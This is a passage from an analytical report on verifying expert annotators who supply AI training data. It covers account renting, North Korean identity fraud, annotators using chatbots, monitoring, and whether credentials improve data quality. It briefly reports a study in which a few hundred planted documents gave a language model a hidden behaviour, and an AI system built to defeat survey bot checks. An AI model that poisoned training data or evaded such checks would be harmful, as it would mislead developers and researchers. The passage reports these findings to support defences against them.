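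Vendors respond to this complaint differently. Mercor argues that using one method for everyone makes its evaluations consistent and fair. It allows up to three retakes but offers no human alternative. It also won't give applicants their recordings or transcripts, so they can't show that the software misheard an answer. micro1 emails feedback to unsuccessful applicants who request it. The World Economic Forum (2025) defends AI interviews partly because a vendor that scores everyone against an explicit rubric can use those scores to explain a refusal, though this defence applies only to vendors that share the explanation.

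### A live interview with a specialist

A vendor could instead have a dermatologist interview dermatologists. Mint reports that Mercor pays dermatologists up to $250 an hour, so half an hour of the interviewer's time could cost $125, not counting preparation or scheduling. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an AI interview costs $1.30 to $3.03, based on a median length of under ten minutes. At the same rate per minute, a 20-minute interview would cost about $2.70 to $6.30.

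For 1,000 applicants, specialist interviews would therefore cost $125,000, and AI interviews would cost at most about $6,300. A vendor could also have the AI interview everyone and specialists interview only the best 50, for a total of about $12,600. This would find impostors among the finalists, but it wouldn't recover good applicants whom the AI had rejected.

The AI's low price also doesn't account for applicants' time. In the second micro1 experiment, saving one hour of a recruiter's time took about 53 hours of applicants' time. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) examines recorded interviews assessed by AI for technology jobs in the United States. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring such an interview reduced the number of applicants who continued by about 53%, and deterred women and the most qualified applicants more than others. Cheap interviews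 may therefore drive away the specialists a vendor most wants.

A specialist can recognise when an unusual answer is correct, ask about a detail that only a practitioner would know, and sometimes notice that an applicant is being coached. But this advantage depends on how the interview is run. An informal chat between colleagues is an unstructured interview, the weakest method in the table above. The specialist should ask every applicant the same core questions, score the answers against a guide written in advance, and leave time for follow-up questions.

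A live interviewer helps verify identity only if they can compare the person on screen with the verified portrait, and a convincing altered video may still fool them. An experienced nurse might also correctly answer many questions meant for a doctor, so the vendor would still need to search the medical register. It would need to check its interviewers in the same way, since an impostor interviewer could admit other impostors.

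## Whether the verified person does the work

Identity, licence and interview checks mostly happen before the work begins, so they don't show who is doing the work a month later. Some account holders sell or rent out their verified accounts. Others log in themselves but submit answers that an AI model wrote.

### The trade in verified accounts

AlgorithmWatch ran two undercover tests of the market for Outlier accounts. In the first, the reporters posed as "Bartolome", the Spanish resident whom "Felix" had asked for help opening an account. Bartolome also tried to buy an account for himself. A seller called "Rehan" offered him one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. Rehan asked for $70, then another $30, and after receiving both demanded $50 more. The reporters stopped paying and never got the account.

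In the second test, the reporters posed as an account owner named "Tudor" and advertised on Facebook for people to do Outlier tasks in return for 40% of the earnings. They spoke to six interested people in Kenya, and to a man in India who instead offered access to an Indian account for $25. One of the Kenyans, "Victor", told Tudor that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another, "Mugo", claimed to manage a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

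These tests show that strangers were seeking other people's identities and offering to work under them, but not that a substitute completed a task. The first test stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, and the second went no further than conversations. Victor showed Tudor an account, and "Jonathan" sent pictures of projects he said he had done on an Italian account. This is stronger evidence than a claim alone, but someone looking for work could have borrowed the pictures.

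Mugo's complaint about 40 blocked accounts may be the most informative statement, since he is selling his team's services and has little reason to invent it. It suggests that Outlier catches some of these operations. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people.

Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 40 "groups and pieces of content" after the reporters contacted it, so it may have closed far fewer than 40 groups. Meta is a large investor in Scale AI, which owns Outlier. The leading AI training companies told Business Insider that they ban reselling accounts and have safeguards against it, but sellers continued to offer accounts on Facebook,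 WhatsApp and Telegram. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had been dealing with fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

The number of groups doesn't show how many accounts change hands. The WhatsApp group where AlgorithmWatch met Felix had about 1,000 members, but some were probably buyers, some were swindlers like Rehan, and some may have belonged to several groups.

### Who takes part and which check fails

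The arrangements differ mainly in whether the verified owner stays involved:

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | An owner who leaves and a buyer who takes over | An identity check made only once |
| Rental | An owner who remains available and a substitute who works for a share | A single check, and often repeated ones |
| Fronting | A person who lends a name and documents, and an outsider who runs the account from the start | Document and face checks at enrolment |
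| Team | A manager, several workers and many borrowed identities | A limit of one account per person |
| Sharing | Relatives or friends who take turns | The assumption that an account's work comes from one person |

A specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that some couriers lend their accounts to friends for free so that people without legal permission to work can earn something. If an annotator lent an account, even for free, the developer would receive work from someone other than the person whose qualifications were checked.

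### When renting pays

Renting has to benefit both the substitute and the owner. Let w be the account's hourly pay, s the substitute's share, and v what the substitute could earn per hour otherwise. Let h be the hours worked each month, q the chance that the vendor bans the account that month, and L what a ban would cost the owner. Ignoring smaller costs, renting pays when both of these hold:

s × w > v

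(1 − s) × w × h > q × L

On an account that pays $35 an hour, a share of 40% to 50% gives the substitute $14 to $17.50. These figures come from different conversations, in which Rehan claimed the $35, AlgorithmWatch offered the 40% and Victor claimed the 50%. The work could be attractive because Outlier's advertised maximum for Tagalog work in the Philippines was $7.50 an hour, and a substitute there could earn roughly twice that while leaving the owner at least half of the pay. However, the owner might not pay the substitute, or the account might be banned before payday.

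The account owner keeps $17.50 to $21 an hour. If the substitute works 80 hours a month for a 40% share, the owner receives $1,680 a month for almost no work. If the chance of a ban is 10% a month, renting out the account is profitable unless losing it would cost the owner more than $16,800.

Given that threshold, bans deter working experts much more than people who open an account only to rent it out. An annotator who rents out her account but also does 40 hours a month of her own work on it, and expects to continue for a year, would lose $16,800 in earnings if banned, so the risk roughly cancels out the benefit of renting. Someone who never intended to do the work would lose only the rent, which they could not have collected without breaking the rules.

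PYMNTS reported pay of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. At that rate, the same shares would give the substitute $160 to $200 an hour and the account's owner $200 to $240. The substitute's share would tempt a paralegal in the attorney's own city as well as someone in a poorer country. The paralegal would still have to satisfy the reviewers, though an AI model could help with that.

### What would change the calculation

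Re-verification (repeating the identity check after enrolment) mainly affects the sale of accounts. A buyer who could otherwise earn $7.50 an hour would gain $2,200 a month by working 80 hours a month on an account that pays $35 an hour. An account that lasts six months is therefore worth up to $13,200 to the buyer. If the vendor requires a new selfie after one month and the seller has disappeared, the account is worth at most $2,200.

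Comparitech made a similar argument in 2019, after studying more than 280 posts about accounts on the freelance platform Upwork. Sellers asked just over $1,330 on average, and the accounts marked as sold averaged around $610. Comparitech blamed one-time identity checks and argued that Uber's random face checks reduced the value of drivers' accounts, although it had no sales figures to support this. These prices also make Rehan's $70 offer look suspicious. A buyer could earn that back in two hours on an account paying $35 an hour, so the owner of a working account would have little reason to sell it at that price.

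Re-verification affects rentals less, because an owner who receives $1,680 a month will probably take a few minutes for a selfie at each new contract. Account rental also persists in delivery work. Fortune (2025) reported a Facebook post that offered an Uber Eats account for as little as $65, in groups whose names advertised rentals.

Unannounced checks during work would be harder to evade. If an account owner who has someone else do the work misses 20% of checks because she is asleep or away from her phone, she has a 59% chance of missing at least one of four checks in a month. An honest annotator is already at her desk and might miss only 2%, but she would still have an 8% chance of missing at least one. Banning people after one miss would therefore remove many honest workers, so a vendor should respond to a miss with another check first.

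**Higher penalties** work only if the vendor also catches people. In the example above, if the chance of a ban is 10%, withholding the last month's pay of $2,800 would add an expected cost of only $280 a month, compared with $1,680 of rent. Doubling the chance of detection raises the owner's expected cost as much as doubling the penalty, and it may be easier for a vendor than collecting money from someone in another country.

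**Equal pay across countries** would remove the reason to rent an account for a qualified substitute who could open their own. Raising the local rate to the substitute's current share may not be enough. If the vendor offered $17.50 an hour in Kenya, an owner abroad could raise the substitute's share to 80% of the $35 rate, or $28, and still collect $7 an hour for very little effort. The local rate would have to be close to $35 before renting stopped benefiting both of them. Equal pay also wouldn't help when a project is closed to a whole country, when the substitute lacks the required qualification, or when both people live in the same city, as in the attorney's case.

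### North Korean workers behind other people's names

The best-documented use of borrowed and stolen identities in remote work involves North Korea. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published by the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), describes skilled workers who pose as nationals of other countries and send their pay to North Korean agencies. Eleven governments issued the alert on 31 July 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

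The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the 2024 revenue from these schemes at nearly $800 million. The announcement doesn't explain how the Treasury calculated that total. Individual prosecutions involve much smaller sums, but their details are easier to verify.

In the largest recent action, American authorities seized about 187 devices and carried out operations at more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas, homes where a helper keeps computers so that workers abroad appear to be in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026) also reports charges against 14 people and two arrests. Greig (2026) writes in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that prosecutors accuse the two arrested Americans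 of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. The department didn't tell Greig whether those charges were connected to the Texas searches.

Two earlier cases ended in convictions. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) covers one, and The Hacker News' *Ukrainian National Sentenced to 5 Years in North Korea IT Worker Fraud* (2026) covers the other:

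| | Two US helpers | Ukrainian identity broker |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Stolen from at least 80 Americans | As many as 871 managed |
| Companies affected | More than 100 | 40 |
| Money | Over $5 million for North Korea | Hundreds of thousands of dollars paid to his clients |
| Sentences | 108 and 92 months | 5 years |

The broker ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent identities, which they used on American freelance platforms. His business resembled the trade in Outlier accounts, though his clients sought IT work.

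Many of these schemes rely on borrowed identities. The eleven governments warn that third parties supply identity documents, attend interviews and sometimes meet an employer in person. A live interview, like a selfie check, can therefore verify someone other than the person who does the work.

Heiner, a researcher with the Security Alliance, found documents used to recruit people to lend their freelance accounts. The worker usually got 80% of the earnings and the lender got 20%. Many of the people targeted seemed to have low incomes. Some didn't understand whom they were helping, and prison sentences can't deter people who don't know they are taking part in a crime.

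The North Korean government reportedly takes most of these workers' wages, so an individual worker's local alternatives have less effect on the incentive. Equal pay can't be the remedy either, because sanctions generally forbid American companies from paying these workers at all. Vendors can only try to detect the accounts and discourage people from lending them.

The link to AI data work is weak so far. The alert mentions web pages, mobile apps, software and blockchain projects, but not annotation. Digi24's *„Mini-armata” de angajați falși a lui Kim Jong Un a invadat Europa*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's security chief has seen North Korean applicants increasingly target jobs in AI and machine learning. He said that Amazon had blocked at least 1,800 operatives since April 2024, but they were seeking jobs at Amazon rather than contracts to write rubrics. Data vendors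 offer well-paid remote programming work that would suit the same applicants, so they have good reason to take precautions. Still, it would be wrong to count any of the $800 million as income from annotation.

### When the right person submits a model's answer

An account owner who does log in may still use an AI model to do the task. If a task pays a fixed $100 and normally takes two hours, an annotator who does it herself earns $50 an hour. If she submits an acceptable answer drafted by a chatbot after 20 minutes, she earns $300 an hour. This is easier than renting out the account because she doesn't have to share the money or trust a stranger. On hourly projects she gains less, unless she claims time she didn't work.

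In a well-known early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to shorten the abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and software trained to recognise AI-written summaries, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was only a few dozen summaries, and chatbots already did the task well, so the estimate is useful as history but doesn't extend to doctors writing rubrics in 2026.

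A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), tested ways to reduce the practice. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a model when nobody had told them whether they could. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. A clear rule is therefore worth having, but a vendor shouldn't assume that everyone follows it.

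Later evidence comes mainly from surveys. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants recruited through Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The true share could be higher, since some people may not have admitted it. These were ordinary research participants, not the specialists Prolific offers separately.

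*The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether an AI system could complete surveys without human help. The system kept a consistent invented identity and passed 99.8% of the attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless respondents. It could also imitate human reading times, mouse movements and typing, including mistakes. This is strong evidence that such checks no longer distinguish people from software. It doesn't show how many survey respondents are software, because Westwood built and ran the system himself.

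It also does not show that a system could do weeks of expert annotation unnoticed, since specialist reviewers check more than whether an answer seems human. But expert annotators have access to much better models than the crowd workers of 2023 did, and a reviewer who sees a competent answer may have no reason to question who wrote it.

None of these studies measured experts working for a data vendor. High pay may make experts behave better, because they have a valuable account to protect, but it may also tempt them more, because each hour saved is worth more. A vendor could find out which effect is stronger by surveying annotators anonymously and comparing the results with a sample of closely supervised work.

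Vendors also need to define which uses of AI they forbid. The buyer still gets a Kenyan accountant's judgement if she uses a chatbot only to correct the grammar of her analysis, but not if the chatbot writes the analysis and she corrects the grammar. If the rules ban all AI use, accountants who use it only for grammar have a reason to hide something harmless, and the vendor will find it harder to learn who is using it to write the analysis.

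### What monitoring can detect

A vendor can repeat the face check, watch the computer, or look for unusual behaviour by the account. Each method detects different things:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Face check at each contract | A sold account whose owner has gone | An owner who returns for the check |
| Unannounced face check during work | A substitute who is far from the owner | A substitute in the same home, or an owner using AI |
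| Screen and paste monitoring | A chatbot on the screen, or a long answer pasted in at once | A chatbot on another device |
| Typing rhythm | A change of typist | A substitute who has typed from the start |
| Patterns across accounts | One operator with many accounts | One owner with one substitute |

Some vendors already monitor workers' computers. Mercor's offer to Katya, the contractor in 凤凰网's article, required her to install monitoring software. Such software can show that someone was active, and perhaps which programs they used. It can't identify the person unless it also checks a face or some other personal trait, and the more it records, the more it intrudes on the worker.

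Typing rhythm is one trait with a published error rate. People differ in how long they hold each key and how quickly they move to the next. In *TypeNet*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021) trained software to compare these patterns, using a dataset of about 168,000 people. Given five earlier samples of a person's typing and a new sample of 50 keystrokes, the software had an equal error rate of 2.2% on ordinary keyboards, meaning it missed 2.2% of impostors when set to wrongly flag 2.2% of genuine users.

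Suppose a vendor has 1,000 accounts, substitutes have taken over 50 of them, and its test achieves the same accuracy. It would flag about 49 of those 50 accounts and about 21 of the 950 honest ones, so three in ten flagged accounts would be honest. If the vendor repeated the test on 20 working days and the errors were independent, 36% of honest annotators would be falsely flagged at least once. The vendor should therefore wait for repeated flags and then request a live face check rather than ban someone whose typing may have changed because they slept badly.

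Identifying people by their typing may also be harder in real annotation than in the research setting, where volunteers typed short sentences they had just read. Experts pause to think, edit earlier passages and paste in references. The vendor must also be sure that the account's owner is typing when it collects the first samples. If Felix had worked on an account from its first day, the software would have learned his rhythm and treated the real owner as the intruder.

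The alert from the eleven governments lists warning signs that a platform can look for in its records, including several accounts using the same identity document or internet address, a payment account in a different name, and an unnaturally high number of working hours. Platforms can use these signs to catch careless or ambitious operators. In one case that Heiner documented, Upwork blocked a borrowed account after the worker had been active for at least 19 hours.

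A careful owner who rents an account to one person may produce none of these signs, because the pay goes to the owner's bank account, the document belongs to the owner and the substitute works normal hours. Honest people can also trigger some of the signs, such as a married couple who are both doctors and share an internet connection. The governments give no error rates for their list, and Outlier gave AlgorithmWatch none for the "behavioral signals" it says it uses. A buyer can ask a vendor what share of test substitutes it caught and how many honest accounts it flagged in the same period.

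Software that classifies finished text is a poor basis for punishing anyone for undisclosed AI use. New models write differently from those the software was trained to detect, and an annotator can rewrite a model's answer in her own words. A record of how the text developed is more informative. False starts and revisions are some evidence of human work, although Westwood's system shows that software can imitate typing too.

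A vendor could also test this directly by having a specialist video-call a random sample of annotators soon after they submit a task. The specialist could compare the annotator's face with the enrolment photograph and ask about her choices, such as why she made a warning about bleeding essential but plain language optional. An unqualified substitute would have trouble with both the face check and the questions. A pharmacist who had submitted a model's draft after reading it carefully might pass, but she would then at least be able to defend the answer.

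## Whether verified experts give better training data

Buyers pay for verified experts mainly because they expect better data. That expectation combines four assumptions:

1. A credential indicates that its holder has knowledge.
2. Knowledge leads to better judgements on the task.
3. The annotator applies the knowledge with care.
4. Better judgements produce a better model.

Verification also improves the data only if it removes people whose work is worse. Suppose a check reduces the share of impostors from x to y. If genuine experts answer correctly with probability e and impostors with probability n, average accuracy rises by:

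(x − y) × (e − n)

A vendor gains little from verifying its annotators if it attracts few impostors or if impostors can do its tasks as well as experts can.

### What experts know that others don't

The best-known measurement of the gap between experts and others is GPQA, a 2023 test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even with more than half an hour of web access on average.

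Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

The two scores differ by 31 percentage points. Suppose again that a check wrongly accepts 5% of impostors and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine experts. The check would then raise average accuracy by about 3 points if 10% of applicants were impostors, and by about 14 points if half were.

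The gap between experts and outsiders is probably smaller on most annotation tasks, because GPQA's questions were deliberately designed so that outsiders would fail. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, already above the outsiders, and later models do much better. An impostor who copies from a chatbot may now pass for an expert on questions like these, but the buyer gets nothing that the chatbot couldn't supply.

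A claimed qualification can be much weaker evidence of skill than a real one. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tests people and language models on whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several. Among native English speakers recruited through Prolific, self-described experts in English did no better than the others, scoring 68.5% against 69.0%. A local group of students with relevant expertise scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The researchers suspect that Prolific's description of the expertise didn't make clear that they meant linguistics. The students may also have paid more attention, so the result doesn't show how much a confirmed degree would have helped.

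### Experts who disagree

Experts often disagree about difficult material, which suggests that knowledge doesn't reliably lead to the right judgement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how people and language models apply written coding rules to texts. On texts where the models agreed, subject experts agreed with each other 93% of the time, and attentive non-experts agreed about as often. On texts where the models disagreed, agreement fell to 60% among experts and by a similar amount among non-experts. The experts could still have been right more often than the non-experts on the hard texts, because agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

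HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, relies on doctors to decide whether an answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had exactly two graders. They judged a criterion met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the doctors did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. In HealthBench's own evaluation, which calculates agreement differently, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between doctors and between doctors and an AI grader.

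Differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Everyone in the dataset was a doctor, so this figure can't be used to judge whether qualifications matter or how an impostor would have graded. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no benefit when doctors graded cases in their own specialty, but they inferred specialties from the cases each doctor received, and they consider the test too weak to rule out a benefit.

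In HealthBench, doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but they suggest that a vendor whose doctors keep disagreeing should check whether the task gives them enough information before it doubts their licences.

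*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI test, found similar disagreement outside medicine. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and required them to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Professionals then compared pieces of work from their own occupations without being told who or what had produced them. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, although each comparison took over an hour on average.

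Suppose one piece of work was always truly better, there were no ties, and graders made independent mistakes. Agreement of 71% would then mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. A buyer could gain a lot by paying for second and third opinions, even when every grader is genuine. The real gain is probably smaller, since some disagreement will be a matter of taste.

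OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, nearly as often as the professionals agreed with each other (71%). But OpenAI had trained the grader to judge as professionals do, so this doesn't show that a developer could have done without the professionals.

### Wrong answers from well-qualified people

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models. It reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The reviewers also had graduate degrees in their fields, but later checks found many doubtful answers.

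In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used a literature-searching AI agent and independent experts to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, gives a rough breakdown in which published research contradicted 30% of the answers and supported 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation.

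HLE's organisers responded with their own review, in which several experts examined each question and its author could answer objections. Later, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes a close review of physics questions.

| Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 29% wrong or misleading |
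| Phan and colleagues | A sample of 300 from the whole set | Experts disputed 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | Experts disputed about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 left undecided |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16 reference answers wrong or physically impossible |

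These results are hard to compare because each check counted something different. Zhai and colleagues looked for flaws in the question, the answer and the explanation, so not all of the 1,143 questions they revised had wrong answers. A disputed answer may also be right. In several cases, one reviewer settled the matter with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

Lack of time is part of the explanation. Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. In that time, a reviewer with a doctorate can't apply much of that training to a problem at the edge of the field.

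The organisers' selection method probably increased the share of wrong answers. They accepted only questions that leading AI models failed, and a model is very likely to "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answers. If the models solve 70% of the sound questions, 285 sound questions survive, along with all 50 flawed ones. The share of wrong answers triples from 5% to about 15%, although the same people wrote the questions. Developers who pay experts to write problems that defeat their latest model create the same selection effect.

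None of these checks included contributors without qualifications, who might well have done worse. The checks do show that a substantial share of answers can remain in doubt despite contributors' degrees and institutional affiliations and a light review.

In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, professional translators who had passed a selection test spent a median of 14 minutes on each passage, while assessors who received the same training materials but hadn't taken the test spent 5 minutes. The extra time suggests more care but doesn't prove better judgement. The test may also have selected patient people, in which case being a professional translator explains less of the difference.

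### From better judgements to a better model

Better annotators can produce a better model, at least when the alternative is bad enough. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives the unreliable ones less influence. On three datasets from crowdworkers of very uneven quality, its models were up to 7.7 percentage points more accurate than those trained with other methods. On a fourth dataset, from trained raters of uniform quality, the method made practically no difference. Developers therefore seem to benefit from giving poor annotators less influence, but only slightly if all their annotators are competent.

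Annotators may need more expertise than they once did. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models, which predict people's ratings, already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. If that is right, an impostor with ordinary knowledge would not improve such a model and might make it worse.

Researchers can test the effect of expertise directly by having different groups label the same material and training a model on each set of labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers, students, a language model and an expert each labelled what the reviewer liked or disliked. The researchers then tested the models on 924 other sentences labelled by two experienced annotators.

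This design measures what a buyer cares about, but it can't separate the effect of qualifications from that of other factors. The "expert" was one doctoral student, who had helped to produce the original labels and now corrected them instead of starting afresh. The student's expertise was experience with the labelling scheme, which the people who wrote the test answers also had. Two annotators also misunderstood the instructions and marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. A vendor could prevent that mistake with a short practice test, but not by checking degrees.

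No published study appears to isolate the effect of verification. The people in the comparisons above differ in training, pay, motivation and how they were recruited, as well as in knowledge. Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme allegedly didn't check degrees, but there was no verified group doing the same work to compare it with.

A vendor could run the missing experiment on whether verification improves training data. It would recruit annotators through one advertisement at one rate of pay, check the qualifications of a randomly chosen half, and remove those who failed. Independent specialists would grade the work without knowing which half it came from, and the developer would train a separate copy of the same model on each half's data. This would measure the gain from the vendor's check in practice, including the effects of its false acceptances and false rejections.

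Researchers could use an existing dataset, MultiPref, to measure the value of expertise on its tasks, though not the value of verifying that expertise. The dataset, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for other purposes, has four ratings of each item from workers with different levels of expertise. Researchers could train one model on the experts' ratings and another on everyone else's, then compare the two.

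### The case for testing the work instead

Some buyers may reasonably ask why they should care who the annotators are. A vendor can mix questions with known answers into annotators' ordinary tasks and keep the people who do well on them. It then makes no difference whether an annotator is a professor, a self-taught enthusiast or someone using a professor's account.

Testing annotators has advantages over checking their credentials. A test measures some of the work, while a degree only suggests that someone will do it well. Testing can expose a genuine expert who is careless, which a search of a medical register can't. It can also continue throughout the project, so a vendor may notice when a good annotator hands the account to a bad one. And the vendor doesn't have to store passports or turn away capable people who learned their subject outside a university.

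A test can also have a known error rate, which vendors rarely publish for their identity checks. Suppose good annotators answer 85% of the hidden questions correctly and poor ones answer 60%:

| Hidden questions | Pass mark | Poor annotators who pass | Good annotators who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 7% |
| 50 | 37 | 3% | 1% |

With 50 short questions, a vendor could separate the two groups well without asking anyone's name.

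*MENLO* (2025), a project on the quality of AI answers in 47 languages, checked both the annotators and their labels. A vendor supplied three annotators for each language after checking their identity, location and fluency. The researchers also hired their own expert for each of 43 languages, after a specialist had interviewed the candidate for half an hour. They compared the vendor's labels with the expert's to find severe errors and blind spots, so they evidently didn't consider the vendor's checks enough evidence of good labels.

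For short tasks with clear answers, checking the work is a better way to control quality than checking credentials. A developer that can run the code or verify the sums it buys learns more from the results than from the annotator's degree.

### When only an expert could check the answer

If 15% of the answers in an answer key are wrong, as checks of HLE suggest can happen, an annotator who is always right will score about 85%, and one who shares the key author's misconceptions could score higher. The vendor therefore needs competent people to write the key. It can't use the key to choose them, so it has to rely on credentials, interviews or reputation at least once.

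Hidden tasks are also expensive when each one is long. If each takes two hours, 50 of them would take an annotator 100 hours and cost $11,100 at Mercor's stated average rate. The vendor would probably use only a handful, which is too few to distinguish a good annotator from a lucky one.

Many expert tasks have no single right answer. Two good doctors could write different rubrics for the warfarin question, and a vendor can't mark one wrong just because it differs from the other. The vendor could instead compare annotators with each other, but this works badly if most of them are unreliable. For example, two impostors could outvote one real cardiologist. On one dataset in *REALM*, a model trained on the majority's labels reached 66.6% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for a model trained on the unfiltered labels.

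Some answers in HLE are extremely hard to check. Some of its questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders often can't confirm from published papers. After expert reviews and repeated attempts by AI models, Zhai and colleagues still couldn't settle 689 of the 2,500 questions. They released these labeled with the kind of specialist needed to resolve them. For such a question, a buyer has little evidence except the question writer's background and explanation.

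An annotator with a high average score can also have a rare but dangerous gap in knowledge. She might answer 98% of general medical questions correctly and be wrong about most drug interactions. The vendor would discover this only if enough of the hidden questions covered interactions. Training and licensing don't guarantee that a doctor knows every interaction, but they make it more likely that she has studied the subject and been tested on it.

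Known-answer questions are the easiest kind for an impostor to answer with an AI model. Someone who wants to damage the data can also answer the test questions they recognise honestly and give bad answers to the rest.

A vendor can get most of the benefits of both approaches by verifying a small group of specialists thoroughly, having them write the answer keys and review random samples of everyone's work, and testing the wider group often. This works less well as tasks become more specialised. If only five people in the pool understand a subject, they have to write the questions, answer them and review each other's work, so their qualifications matter a great deal.

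### Holding a contributor responsible

Buyers may want to know who their annotators are even if verification doesn't improve the average answer. If something goes wrong, they may need to exclude the annotator, ask for an explanation or sue. Average quality is also a poor measure of the risk, because a few malicious contributors could do disproportionate damage. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that a few hundred planted documents could give a language model a hidden behaviour, even when they made up a tiny part of its training data. One busy annotator could submit that many answers, although reviewers might catch some of them.

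These remedies require different information. To keep someone out, a vendor needs to recognise the person on a second attempt, which a personhood credential could allow without revealing a name. To ask for an explanation, the vendor needs working contact details for whoever wrote the answer. A lawsuit requires a legal name and a country where a court can enforce its judgment. The vendor also needs a record of who submitted each item, so the developer can remove everything else that person contributed.

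Knowing who contributors are helps with honest mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) required each contributor's name and institution, partly for accountability. This didn't prevent wrong answers, but the organisers could go back to an author when a reviewer objected, and sometimes the author was right. In the review of biology, chemistry and health questions, a single reviewer's objection would have marked 25% as disputed. With several reviewers and a reply from the author, the figure was about 18%.

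The deterrent effect of verification is harder to demonstrate. A cardiologist who works under her own name has a reputation to protect, and she may take more care if she knows the vendor can trace a false answer to her. But none of the studies above compares named annotators with anonymous ones, so the size of this effect is unknown. A threat to sue does little to deter an annotator whose errors nobody reviews, or a government-backed attacker in a country that won't enforce the judgment.

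If an attacker rents Dr Ruiz's account or steals her identity, the name on the account will lead the vendor to question and exclude her instead of the attacker. To hold the right person responsible, the vendor needs evidence of who was using the account when each answer came in.

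## Which qualified people the checks exclude

A real cardiologist can fail a vendor's checks because her phone is too old or because she can't get a police certificate from a country she left years ago. Requirements that each exclude few people can together exclude many. If a vendor sets eight requirements and each stops 2% of honest, qualified applicants, about 15% will fail at least one, assuming the failures are independent. In practice the failures overlap. A refugee doctor may lack both a passport and a police certificate, and have a degree from a university that doesn't answer verification requests. This overlap makes the total number of people excluded smaller, but the same groups fail several checks.

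### Phones, networks and addresses

Mercor sets these requirements, among others, in its guides for contractors:

| Requirement | Honest people who may fail it |
|---|---|
| A phone running at least iOS 17.6 or Android 9 | People with older phones and no newer one to borrow |
| A mobile number from a carrier | People who use an internet number, such as Google Voice |
| Residence in a supported country | Everyone in 86 listed locations |
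| No VPN, proxy or similar tool | People who hide their location for safety |
| Every home address from the past seven years | People who moved often or were never formally registered |
| Police certificates, for some countries | Former residents who can't apply from abroad |

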